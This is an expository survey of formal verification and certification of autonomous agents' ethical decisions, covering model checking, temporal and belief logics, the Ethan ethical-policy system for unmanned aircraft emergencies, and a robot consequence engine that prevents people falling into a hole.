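# Formal verification and certification of autonomous agents' ethical choices, including consent

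## Basic ideas of verifying and certifying an autonomous agent

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a requirement written in logic. Engineers use it on hardware and software whose failure would be dangerous or costly. Since about 2011, researchers have also applied it to the choices of autonomous agents. They first checked whether an agent follows legal rules, then whether it picks the least unethical plan available, and, from 2022, whether it asks for consent where it must and respects a refusal. Part of the aim is to give regulators evidence for deciding whether a system may operate.

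A robot is helping a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home when the user falls. The robot detects someone on the floor, and the user tells it not to call for help. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti et al., 2026) works through this case for a real prototype. Its draft rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of a fall, unless the user does not assent, in which case the robot must not call in that time.

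A robot can fail in three ways: it can break its rule, the rule can be wrong, or the robot can be mistaken about what the user wants. A robot can avoid any one of these failures and still have the other two. One candidate design broke the rule by giving priority to the cooking task already under way, and so placed the call too late. The draft rule is itself flawed, because an unconscious person cannot assent and the rule therefore forbids the call when the user needs it most. Calinescu and colleagues fixed this by narrowing the exception to users who are responsive. The robot can also misjudge what the user wants if its speech recogniser mishears a "no". Most of the proofs in this field concern only whether the agent follows its rules.

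### Agents, reasons and norms

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. A remote-controlled robot is not autonomous under this definition, while one that plans its own path to a goal set by somebody else is partly autonomous.

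Much of the work on verifying autonomous agents concerns BDI agents, programs whose decisions are written in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans being carried out). In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) give the example of an agent that, if it has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's data, which may be false and does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

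Because the agent's beliefs and goals appear in the program as symbols, an analyst can check why it acts as well as what it does. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two speeding cars. One has a false belief about the speed limit, and the other believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A log of speeds would not be enough to distinguish the two, although the first car needs better information and the second raises a question about its rules. A neural network has no such symbols to read. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) therefore recommends symbolic programs for the high-level decisions of safety-critical systems, and learned components only for jobs that suit them better, such as recognising objects in images.

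The same division keeps the checking feasible. In an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot handles the continuous mathematics of flying there. The agent usually receives alerts about whether a threshold has been reached, rather than exact sensor values, so a program can list the situations in which the agent must choose.

An agent acts among other parties, which in the care case are the user, the care provider and whoever answers the emergency call. People, organisations and software agents acting together under shared norms form a sociotechnical system, and a norm is a rule that obliges, permits, forbids or empowers one of the parties. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, give examples for driverless cars. The manufacturer commits itself to the owner to apply all mandated updates; the owner authorises the manufacturer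 to record operating data; the manufacturer may not share those data with third parties without consent. A norm does not physically stop a party as a lock does, so a party can break it and may then have to account for doing so. Consent is an act by which one party permits another to do what would otherwise infringe the first party's rights. It is harder to define what makes consent valid. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, proposes criteria, which a later section discusses.

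### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirement, while validation checks whether the requirement is the right one. Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version of the distinction: "Am I building the product right?" versus "Am I building the right product?" A robot that perfectly obeyed the rule about the unconscious user would pass verification, but the rule itself fails validation.

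No proof can fully settle validation because, as Lampson (2020) points out in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*, there is no further standard against which to prove that a specification is what one wants. A proof can still show that a set of rules cannot all be kept, but not which rule should give way. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) cites Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a double white line. On a narrow road with a badly parked car, a driver who wants to get past must break one of these rules.

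Certification is an independent body's determination that a system complies with the applicable regulations. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. The applicant submits evidence, which can include a proof. Fisher, Dennis and Webster see an opportunity here, because safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program replaces the pilot, an analyst can examine the program's choices instead of assuming they are good.

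### A robot and a red sign

The most common technique is model checking, which searches every reachable state or run of a system for a violation of the requirement. For example, suppose a robot must not enter a room while the sign on the door is red. The robot can be waiting in the corridor, at the door, or inside the room, and the sign can be red or green, so there are six states. At each step, either the sign changes or the robot moves. If the robot sees green while it waits, it may drive to the door and go in. An interlock keeps the sign from changing while the robot is inside.

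| State | Robot | Sign | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | waiting | red | 2 |
| 2 | waiting | green | 1, 3 |
| 3 | at the door | green | 4, 5 |
| 4 | at the door | red | 3, 6 |
| 5 | inside | green | 2 |
| 6 | inside | red | 1 |

The requirement comes next. Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). The operator □ means "always", at every moment of a run, and ◇ means "eventually", at some moment. Since the sign cannot change while the robot is inside, the robot can be inside under a red sign only if it entered under one, and the rule becomes

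□¬(inside ∧ red).

The checker starts in state 1 and follows every arrow. State 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to both 4 and 5. None of these five states breaks the requirement, but 4 leads to 6, where the robot is inside and the sign is red. The checker stops and returns the path 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 as a counterexample, a run that breaks the requirement. In this run, the sign turns green, the robot drives to the door, the sign turns red again, and the robot goes in anyway because it looked at the sign only once.

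The counterexample also suggests the repair, which is for the robot to look at the door again and go back to waiting if the sign is red. State 4 now leads to 3 or 1 instead of 3 or 6. A second search visits states 1 to 5, finds no arrows to new states, and ends. Infinitely many runs are possible, some of them endless, but they all stay within these five states, so the finite search proves the rule for every run.

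### Why a robot that never moves passes

An engineer could also repair the first design more crudely, by deleting the step from 2 to 3. The robot would then wait in the corridor for ever, and □¬(inside ∧ red) would hold. As Lampson puts it, "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." A safety requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, and inaction is often the easiest way to meet it. Likewise, an agent that never does anything for anybody will never act without consent.

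Designers therefore add a liveness requirement, that something good eventually happens. For the toy robot this could be ◇inside, or □◇inside if it should keep coming back. For a care robot it could be □(fall ⇒ ◇call), meaning that every fall is eventually followed by a call. No finite part of a run can violate such a requirement if it has no deadline, because the good thing might still happen. If the robot must call within four minutes of a fall, it has violated the requirement once four minutes pass without a call.

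Liveness is usually harder to prove than safety. Even the properly repaired robot fails ◇inside, because the sign can switch between red and green forever (1, 2, 1, 2, …) while the robot never gets a turn. Guaranteeing the robot a turn is not enough, because the sign might go red each time it reaches the door. The proof works only if we assume that the robot eventually uses its chances to leave the corridor and that the sign sometimes stays green long enough for it to enter. The table also contains a hidden assumption of this kind. The only way out of state 1 is for the sign to turn green, so the sign cannot stay red forever in any run.

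Gruteser, Leuschel and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they used a real tool on a problem of about the same size. In *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* they model a pedestrian light and a car light. The checker explores six states and seven transitions and finds no unsafe state, but the requirement that the cars always eventually get a green light is false, because one loop switches only the pedestrian light. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that, for robots that move among people, a liveness proof usually needs some reasonable limit on how others behave. For instance, someone may cross the robot's path but may not trap it in a corner.

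A requirement with such an assumption, like "if the surroundings behave, the robot makes progress", also holds when the robot's own choices keep the surroundings from behaving as assumed. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated robot controllers automatically from logical specifications, and some controllers that met their specification could still enter cycles from which the goal was unreachable. They now check each controller for such cycles before putting it on a robot.

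### What the agent believes

So far the formulas have been about the world. A program has no direct access to the world, only to its sensor readings, and nobody can supply a perfect model of everything outside it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, respond by changing what they prove. With **B** for "the agent believes", the safety requirement □¬bad becomes □**B**¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is the case), and ◇good becomes ◇**B** good. Fisher, Dennis and Webster add **I** for "the agent intends" and require

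**B**(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬**I**φ,

so that an agent which believes that φ would lead to something bad never intends φ. They argue that people judge one another in much this way, by whether someone made the safest choice they could on the information they had.

The first, faulty version of the toy robot saw a green sign, kept the belief that the sign was green, and entered because of that belief. If it never looked again, it would never believe that it was inside under a red sign, so it would meet the requirement about beliefs but fail the one about the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster would call such an agent "innocent" because it did not knowingly do wrong, but they acknowledge that someone else has to analyse how accurate and reliable its beliefs are. The toy robot's belief was out of date because of how the robot was programmed, and a second look would have corrected it. A proof about beliefs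 alone would not have revealed this fault. The same problem would arise if an agent acted on consent that the user had since withdrawn.

A robot dog for older adults shows how much the two analyses can differ in a working system. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that asks "Are you okay?" when it detects signs of a possible emergency. An "okay" ends the episode. Without an answer, the robot raises the alarm after 60 seconds, or after 40 or 20 if the signs are stronger. All 105 automated trials of these decision rules passed. Yet someone asleep on the sofa, lying down with eyes closed, may not hear the question, and the robot will then raise the alarm as its rules require. Meng and colleagues did not measure how accurately the system perceives different users in different homes.

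### Searching, testing and the program itself

Those 105 trials were tests, and passing tests is weaker evidence than a completed search. They covered 21 configurations, five times each, and left out the spoken commands "help", "okay", "stop" and "reset", which the team showed working only in demonstrations. Lampson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence." The toy robot's fault appears only if the sign changes in the short interval between the look and the entry, so a tester could easily run a hundred trials without triggering it. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a real fault of this sort in an autonomous vehicle. The planner could command a sharp turn, the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system braked when the vehicle strayed from its path towards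 an obstacle. Although each part was simple, together they could leave the vehicle stuttering in the middle of an intersection, because braking slowed it and so tightened the steering limit that had made it stray.

Testing has its own strengths, and it can involve the real machine. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Exhaustive search quickly comes to require a lot of computation, since an agent with 20 yes-or-no inputs can face more than a million combinations at a single moment.

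A checker can search either a model of the program or the program itself. In ordinary model checking, someone first writes a model, as in the table above, and the proof holds for that model. If the programmer then forgets the second look at the door, the robot will enter under a red sign even though the proof is correct. Dennis and colleagues instead check the program itself, for agents that run on Java. Their tool, AJPF, uses a modified version of the software that executes Java programs to take the agent's code through every possible execution. Wherever information could arrive from outside, it tries the case where the information arrives and the case where it does not. The aircraft studies in the next section used AJPF. Checking the program itself removes the risk that model and code differ, but it is typically much slower.

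Checking the program does not ensure that its inputs match the world. The toy proof relies on the interlock and treats the robot's second look and its entry as a single step, during which the sign cannot change. If a caretaker can override the interlock, or the robot needs two seconds to cross the threshold, the robot may be inside while the sign is red.

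## Proving that an unmanned aircraft picks the least unethical plan, 2011–2016

UK guidance required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the standards of manned ones, so an aircraft maker that replaced the pilot with a program had to supply evidence about the program's decisions. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) began with the written part of a pilot's duties, the UK's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. They picked three rules and asked whether a model checker could prove that a control program obeys them.

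### Three Rules of the Air

Under the head-on rule, two aircraft approaching head-on and in danger of colliding must each turn right. Under the aerodrome rule, an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. The taxi rule forbids taxiing without permission. Webster and colleagues chose these rules because they were clear, while many others depend on ideas like likelihood or the other pilot's intention. They also wanted rules that could conflict, as the head-on and aerodrome rules do when two aircraft meet near an aerodrome. They left out rules about specific heights and distances and reduced all the ways of being "told otherwise", such as ground signals or a controller's instruction, to one yes-or-no item.

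Their first control program was a simple model for a checker called SPIN. The program receives reports of approaching aircraft from a sensor unit, reports of a wrong heading from a navigation manager, and messages from air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager send alerts at arbitrary moments, and the model does not represent the sky or other aircraft. SPIN tried every possible sequence of alerts and confirmed each rule within milliseconds.

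The team then wrote a richer version in Gwendolen, a language for BDI agents that researchers at Liverpool and Durham designed for verification. A Gwendolen program consists of initial beliefs, initial goals and a set of plans of the form

trigger : guard ← body.

The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists what the agent must believe for the plan to apply. The body is a series of steps that can add or remove beliefs, set further goals, or hand an action such as following a route to another part of the aircraft. In one plan, for example, the trigger is the goal of dealing with an approaching object and the guard is the belief that flight is normal. The body deletes that belief, changes the direction to "right" and records that an emergency manoeuvre is under way. The program has 44 plans.

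AJPF can check such a program directly because the Gwendolen interpreter is itself a Java program. It builds on Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center, and adds operators for what an agent believes, wants, intends and does. For the aircraft, the three rules become

□(**B** objectIsApproaching ⇒ **B** direction(right))

□(**B** changeHeading ∧ **B** nearAerodrome ∧ ¬**B** toldOtherwise ⇒ ¬**B** direction(right))

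□(**B** taxiing ⇒ **B** taxiClearanceGiven).

The agent satisfied all three formulas. It therefore never believes both that an object is approaching and that the agent itself is changing heading near an aerodrome without other instructions. If it did, the head-on and aerodrome formulas would require it both to believe and not to believe that it was heading right. The programmers had settled this conflict by giving collision avoidance priority over navigation.

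Webster and colleagues removed that priority to test whether the check could catch a realistic mistake. The faulty aircraft began turning right to avoid the object, then turned left to follow its navigation. Checking the head-on rule with AJPF revealed the fault. The richer program took much longer to check, at minutes or hours per rule.

Good pilots use judgement, which they call airmanship, when applying the head-on rule. If the oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would then make a collision much more likely. The team added plans that make the agent turn left if it believes the other aircraft intends to turn left, and right if it believes the other intends to turn right or does not know. This better agent does not satisfy the original head-on formula, so the team replaced it with three formulas, one for each belief about the other aircraft's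 intention, and verified all three with AJPF. The change is sensible, but no proof supports it, only the analysts' judgement that the rule as written was not quite the one they wanted.

The formulas also don't establish whether the aircraft detects the object. In an earlier report on the project, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the same team used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to study a sensor that misses 5% of approaching objects. The aircraft then turned right as required in only about 87% of the runs in which an object approached. This is below 95%, presumably because a run can contain several encounters and one miss breaks the rule. For comparison, certifiers often require that a single fault that could be catastrophic occur at most once in a billion flying hours.

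The formulas can also be wrong. The earlier report prints the taxi rule with a stray ¬, so the rule as printed requires that a taxiing aircraft *not* believe it has clearance. The 2011 paper prints the rule correctly.

### Ranking what a pilot should avoid

Pilots also observe limits that nobody has written down. We assume that a civilian pilot does not intend to commit murder with the aircraft and will break the Rules of the Air to save a life. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) asked how a program could meet such expectations in a way that a regulator could check. Their system, Ethan, extends Gwendolen with an ethical policy, which ranks ethical concerns by how bad it is to violate each.

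Ronald Arkin and colleagues had already proposed an ethical governor for military aircraft, a component that vetoes unethical actions. A veto does not help if every option is bad. For example, an aircraft's brakes might fail on the runway while another aircraft is crossing ahead. If a governor forbids swerving left because of the damage and right because a person is standing there, the aircraft keeps rolling towards the other one. Ethan instead treats such concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate if no other option is more ethical.

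Dennis and colleagues start from four general concerns. Harming people is the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. These are too general for a program to apply directly. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when the aircraft is on the ground and be harmless when it is in the air. The programmer therefore writes a separate list for each context, which in the prototype is a phase of flight such as taxiing or landing. Each entry has the form

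E(*c*, φ, *i*),

where *c* is the context, φ is a concrete outcome that would violate a concern in that context, and *i* is its rank. Rank 1 is the least serious, and higher ranks are worse.

Each list is supposed to refine the general ranking, but the programmer writes it by hand and the system doesn't check that the two agree. In two of the three worked examples, damage to the aircraft ranks below damage to property, the reverse of the general order. Most people would probably prefer this order, but it means that someone who approved only the general ranking would not know how the aircraft will behave.

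### When the ordinary plans run out

In normal operation the policy has almost no effect. Dennis and colleagues assume that the programmer's plans are ethical and that someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air. The policy matters when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried a plan that did not work.

Ethan changes Gwendolen's reasoning cycle to deal with these cases. When the agent needs a plan for a goal, it now does the following:

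1. It collects the plans whose trigger and guard fit the situation and discards any that it has already tried for this goal.
2. If none are left, it sends an external planner the goal and the list of concerns that apply in the current context.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating.
4. The agent adds these to its library and carries out the most ethical one.
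5. If that plan fails, the agent moves on to the most ethical of those it has not tried.

The planner receives the concerns but not their ranks. The team considered sending it the whole policy and letting it return the best plan, but preferred to keep the policy private. Withholding the ranks also keeps the choice between plans inside the program that AJPF can check. The plans' labels come from outside that program, so the proof assumes they are correct. The prototype had no real planner, and the team instead wrote a fixed set of labelled plans for each scenario.

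### The order over plans

The agent favours plans that violate the fewest concerns, "both in number and in gravity". Gravity comes first. To compare two plans, we list the ranks of the concerns that each one violates and start at the highest rank. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is more ethical. If they tie, we go down one rank and compare again. If they tie all the way down, the plans are equally ethical. Writing *n*ᵣ(*p*) for the number of concerns of rank *r* that plan *p* violates, *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ if there is some rank *i* such that

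*n*ᵢ(*p*₁) < *n*ᵢ(*p*₂), and *n*ₖ(*p*₁) = *n*ₖ(*p*₂) for every *k* > *i*.

The 2013 paper's definition of a more ethical plan has two clauses, and the first contains an error. S₁ and S₂ are the sets of concerns that plans *p*₁ and *p*₂ violate. As printed, the first clause makes *p*₁ more ethical if S₂ contains a concern that outranks every concern in S₂. This condition can never hold, because no concern outranks itself. The comparison must be with S₁, so that *p*₁ is more ethical if *p*₂ violates something worse than anything *p*₁ violates. The second clause covers ties between the plans' most serious concerns. It requires each more serious concern in S₁ to have "exactly one" counterpart in S₂, which works only if we pair the concerns one to one.

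Later accounts of the 2016 journal version support this reading. In a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis compares two plans by setting aside the concerns that both violate. The worse plan is the one whose worst remaining violation is more serious. If their worst remaining violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

Taken literally, this summary can disagree with the rank-by-rank comparison when different concerns share a rank. For example, plan A might violate one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and two of rank 2. B is better under the rank-by-rank comparison because it violates nothing at rank 3, but A is better under the summary because it violates two concerns instead of three. None of the aircraft cases depends on the difference, but a programmer would have to choose which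 rule to implement.

### Three emergencies

The team developed its scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The ranked concerns are damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), hitting airport hardware (2), hitting people (3) and hitting a manned aircraft (4). In another, the unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and has to land, but cannot find a safe site. The ranked concerns are damaging the unmanned aircraft (1), breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), hitting objects on the ground (3), damaging critical infrastructure (4) and hitting people (5).

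| Emergency | Plan | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | 2, 1 |
| Brake failure | Turn right | 3, 1 |
| Brake failure | Continue straight on | 4 |
| Low fuel | Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Low fuel | Field with people | 5, 2 |
| Low fuel | Empty public road | 4, 2 |

When the brakes fail, the aircraft rejects continuing straight on because it is the only plan that risks violating a concern of rank 4, even though it is also the only plan that violates just one concern. Turning right risks hitting the staff member, a rank 3 concern, and turning left does not, so the aircraft turns left.

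When fuel is low, Ethan first rules out the field with people, because landing there would be a rank 5 violation. Landing on the road or in the field with power lines would be a rank 4 violation, since both risk damaging critical infrastructure. The field with power lines also carries a rank 3 risk of hitting objects on the ground, so the aircraft lands on the road. Adding up the ranks would also favor the road, which totals 6, compared with 7 for the field with people and 10 for the field with power lines. But if the road were closed, a system that added up ranks would land among the people. Ethan would choose the field with power lines, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one.

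The code listing for the brake failure wrongly reverses the ranking in the text, giving 4 to damaging the aircraft itself and 1 to hitting the manned aircraft. With those numbers, left becomes {4, 3}, right becomes {4, 2} and straight on becomes {1}, so the order over plans selects driving on towards the manned aircraft. Dennis and colleagues instead report a left turn, which fits the ranks in their text, and their second listing gives the worst concern the highest number. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, also restate the general ranking with harm to people as the worst violation. A model checker would catch such a mistake in a working system if the analyst wrote the requirement from the intended ranking, but not if the analyst copied the order from the code.

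In the third scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and behaves erratically. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder stays on a collision course. The program has no other plan for this goal, so the agent requests more from the planner and receives three. Turning left would break the right-turn rule (rank 2). An emergency landing would break the 500-foot rule (2) and risk hitting objects on the ground (3) and other aircraft (4). Returning to base would risk hitting other aircraft (4). The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. Both remaining plans carry a rank 4 risk, but only the landing also carries a rank 3 risk, so the agent heads for base and escapes.

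Here a legal rule is ranked among other concerns, so the aircraft breaks it to avoid a collision, as a good pilot would. Acting without someone's consent could be ranked in the same way.

### What AJPF verified

The team used the intruder scenario for verification. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each of the three plans could succeed or fail, and AJPF explored every order in which the agent might attempt them. With φ₁ for the right-turn rule, φ₂ for the 500-foot rule, φ₃ for hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ for hitting aircraft, it verified

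□(**B** concern(φ₁) ⇒ **B** others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(**B** concern(φ₂) ⇒ **B** others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(**B** concern(φ₃) ⇒ **B** others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(**B** concern(φ₄) ⇒ **B** others_violate([φ₄])).

Ethan adds the belief concern(φ) whenever its selected plan violates φ. The belief others_violate(L) holds if every plan the agent has not yet tried violates at least one concern in the list L. The formula for φ₄ therefore means that if the agent picks a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan carries that risk too. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

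An agent that returned to base before trying the left turn would fail this test, because turning left violates only φ₁. But the formulas test only whether the agent avoids the most serious violations, not whether it breaks ties correctly. Suppose the left turn failed and a faulty agent then chose the emergency landing over the return to base. The landing is worse, since it adds violations at ranks 3 and 2. Yet all four formulas would still hold, because the return to base violates φ₄ and φ₄ is in every list. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they do not list any.

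### The 2016 version

The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), states the result as a proof that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for building verified ethical properties into AI development, adds the other necessary qualification in describing this work, which is that the plan is the most ethical according to a specified policy.

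The 2016 paper also stated the framework more generally, in terms that Dennis and Fisher repeat. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. A policy is a finite set of such principles with an order that compares any two and allows ties. Every policy includes an empty principle, Eφ₀, which the agent satisfies whatever it does. It ranks below all the others, so a plan that violates any real principle is worse than one that violates none.

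Dennis describes three ways the team searched the aircraft's choices. The 2013 paper includes only one of these, which varies whether plans succeed. Another uses plans with no content. The checker assigns these plans every combination of violated concerns and tests whether the agent always selects the least unethical one. This is a much better test of the order itself because it does not depend on which plans a particular emergency offers. For instance, it can include the tie between a plan at rank 4 and a plan at ranks 4, 3 and 2, provided the requirement specifies which should win.

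The remaining search keeps the plans and their consequences fixed and varies which plans are available. In Dennis and Fisher's example, an aircraft making an emergency landing has four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people, an empty public road and an empty field. The checker tried the combinations of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. An agent could follow its policy perfectly and still fail this test if someone had ranked the concerns badly, so Dennis and Fisher class the test as closer to validation than to verification. However, the test covers only the situations that someone thought to describe, and people must agree beforehand on the correct answer.

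### Labels, contexts and scale

The proofs depend heavily on the planner's labels. Suppose that in the brake-failure case the planner overlooks the member of staff. Turning right would then appear to risk only damage to the aircraft itself (rank 1), so the aircraft would choose it over turning left (ranks 2 and 1). It would hit the person, yet the proof that it picks the least unethical plan would still be correct. The prototype's planners were hard-coded, so this could not happen by accident, and we can't use the prototype to estimate how often a real planner would get the labels wrong.

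Even correct labels record only that a plan risks violating a concern, not how likely or how serious the violation would be. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore counts as worse than a near certainty of bringing down a power line. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster named probability and degrees of seriousness as the next things to add, and in 2021 Dennis still listed risk and uncertainty among the questions to explore.

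Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that Ethan treats hitting people and hitting aircraft as unrelated concerns, although both are clearly about safety. They know of no good account of what should count as a single concern. This affects the results because the ordering of plans depends on the number of violations. If a programmer splits one concern into two of equal rank, a plan that violates it now has two violations and may lose a comparison it would previously have won.

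Dennis and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two contexts overlap, their lists may not combine into a single ranking. For example, if one ranks φ₂ as worse than φ₁ and the other ranks φ₃ as worse than φ₁, nothing determines whether φ₂ or φ₃ is worse, so the agent cannot choose between a plan that violates φ₂ and one that violates φ₃. For unfamiliar contexts, the team suggests, as future work, giving the surroundings their own agent. The aircraft would send it general concerns, such as not harming people, and receive the concrete outcomes that would violate them there.

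The verification also has a technical problem. AJPF's requirement language could not refer to ethical concerns, so the team made Ethan store them as beliefs, along with the plans it had tried and some rules for reasoning about both. Because agents act on their beliefs, additions made only for verification could in principle change the behaviour being verified. Dennis and colleagues call this undesirable and describe their verification as preliminary.

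They also leave open how the method scales. The scenario has only 54 states because it has one goal and three emergency plans. The 2011 aircraft program, which had 44 plans and no ethical reasoning, took minutes or hours to check for each rule. The number of label combinations to search also grows quickly. With five concerns, each plan can have any of 32 sets of labels, so three plans give 32,768 combinations before accounting for what succeeds or fails.

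Finally, the agent chooses its actions using a policy it is given, and AJPF could just as easily verify an agent whose policy ranked hitting people as least unethical. Later researchers, including members of the same team, studied how to check the rules themselves.

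## Checking ethical governors and the rules they follow, 2014–2024

Ethan's proofs assumed that an outside planner had labelled every plan correctly. The roboticist Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a robot that instead predicts the consequences of its own actions. In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu presented its "consequence engine" in *Towards an ethical robot*. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates its possible next actions and the movements of others nearby. The engine works as an ethical governor, blocking options whose simulated outcomes are bad, while the ordinary controller still picks the action. According to an article on the robotics website Robohub, the engine simulates about 30 actions every half second.

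### A robot that blocks the way to a hole

In the test case, a person is walking towards a hole that the robot can see. The engine scores the outcome of each action for each party, with 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows all the robot's safe actions. Otherwise it allows only the actions with the least bad outcome for the person. If driving on lets the person fall (10) and blocking the path causes a collision (4), the robot has to block the path, although it normally avoids collisions.

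The group tried this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people. These stand-ins drove towards the hole but turned away from obstacles, so the robot could save a stand-in by moving close to it. With one stand-in, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, attributed the variation to noise and starting conditions, which affected which stand-in moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

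In *On internal models part 2*, a blog post about the experiment, Winfield (2014) claimed only that even minimally ethical robots could be useful, not that the robot was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept.

The program on the robots scored each action with a weighted sum of progress to the target, danger to the robot and danger to the "humans", and chose the action with the highest score. It did not contain the if-then rule. Whether danger to a person always outweighed progress to the target depended on the weights, and model checking works poorly with arbitrary numbers. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check.

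### Filtering actions by who gets hurt

The new engine has a list of actors in order of priority, here humans and then the robot. For each action *a* and actor *h*, it adds up the severity of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for *h*. Call this total *s*(*a*, *h*). The engine then keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

keep(*h*, *A*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : *s*(*a*, *h*) ≤ *s*(*a*′, *h*) for every *a*′ ∈ *A*}.

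It applies this filter for humans first and then filters the remaining actions for the robot, so a benefit to the robot can't outweigh a worse outcome for a human. Suppose the robot can drive on (human 10, robot 0), block the path (human 4, robot 4), or block the path by a route that takes it into the hole (human 4, robot 10). The first filter removes driving on, and the second removes the route into the hole. If several actions pass both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its target.

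"Human" in this list is a type, so the engine adds together the outcomes for all humans. Dennis and colleagues chose this to minimise the number of people harmed. Adding outcomes also allows trade-offs that Ethan's rank-by-rank comparison rules out. Bumping into two people (8) is better than letting one fall (10), but bumping into three (12) is worse. The experiments had only two humans, so this trade-off never arose.

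AJPF needs a finite world, so the team replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the middle, and the robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that no human ever falls, because that claim is false. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, which is the nearest square to the target that it can safely reach. From there, the hole can lie directly between the robot and the second human, so the robot cannot reach that human in a straight line without falling in. The engine checks only one action ahead, so it allows the first move, which harms nobody at the time.

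The team then proved something weaker about each human. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a talk, puts it roughly as follows: the human never falls, provided that the robot has a safe route to the human every time it thinks the human is in danger. The formula printed in 2015 for the first human, h1, is slightly different:

□(**B** danger(h1) ∧ **B** path_to(h1)) ⇒ □¬**B** fallen(h1).

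With the brackets placed like this, the formula's "if" condition is that h1 is in danger at every moment of the run. Nobody is in danger at the start, so the formula would be true of any robot, including one that never moved. To match Dennis's wording, the formula should be □(**B** danger(h1) ⇒ **B** path_to(h1)).

The team pointed out that even the intended property could have failed. If both humans approached the hole at once and the robot could reach either, it would have to leave one at risk. The proof succeeded for both humans only because, whenever both approached at once, the hole already blocked the robot's path to the second.

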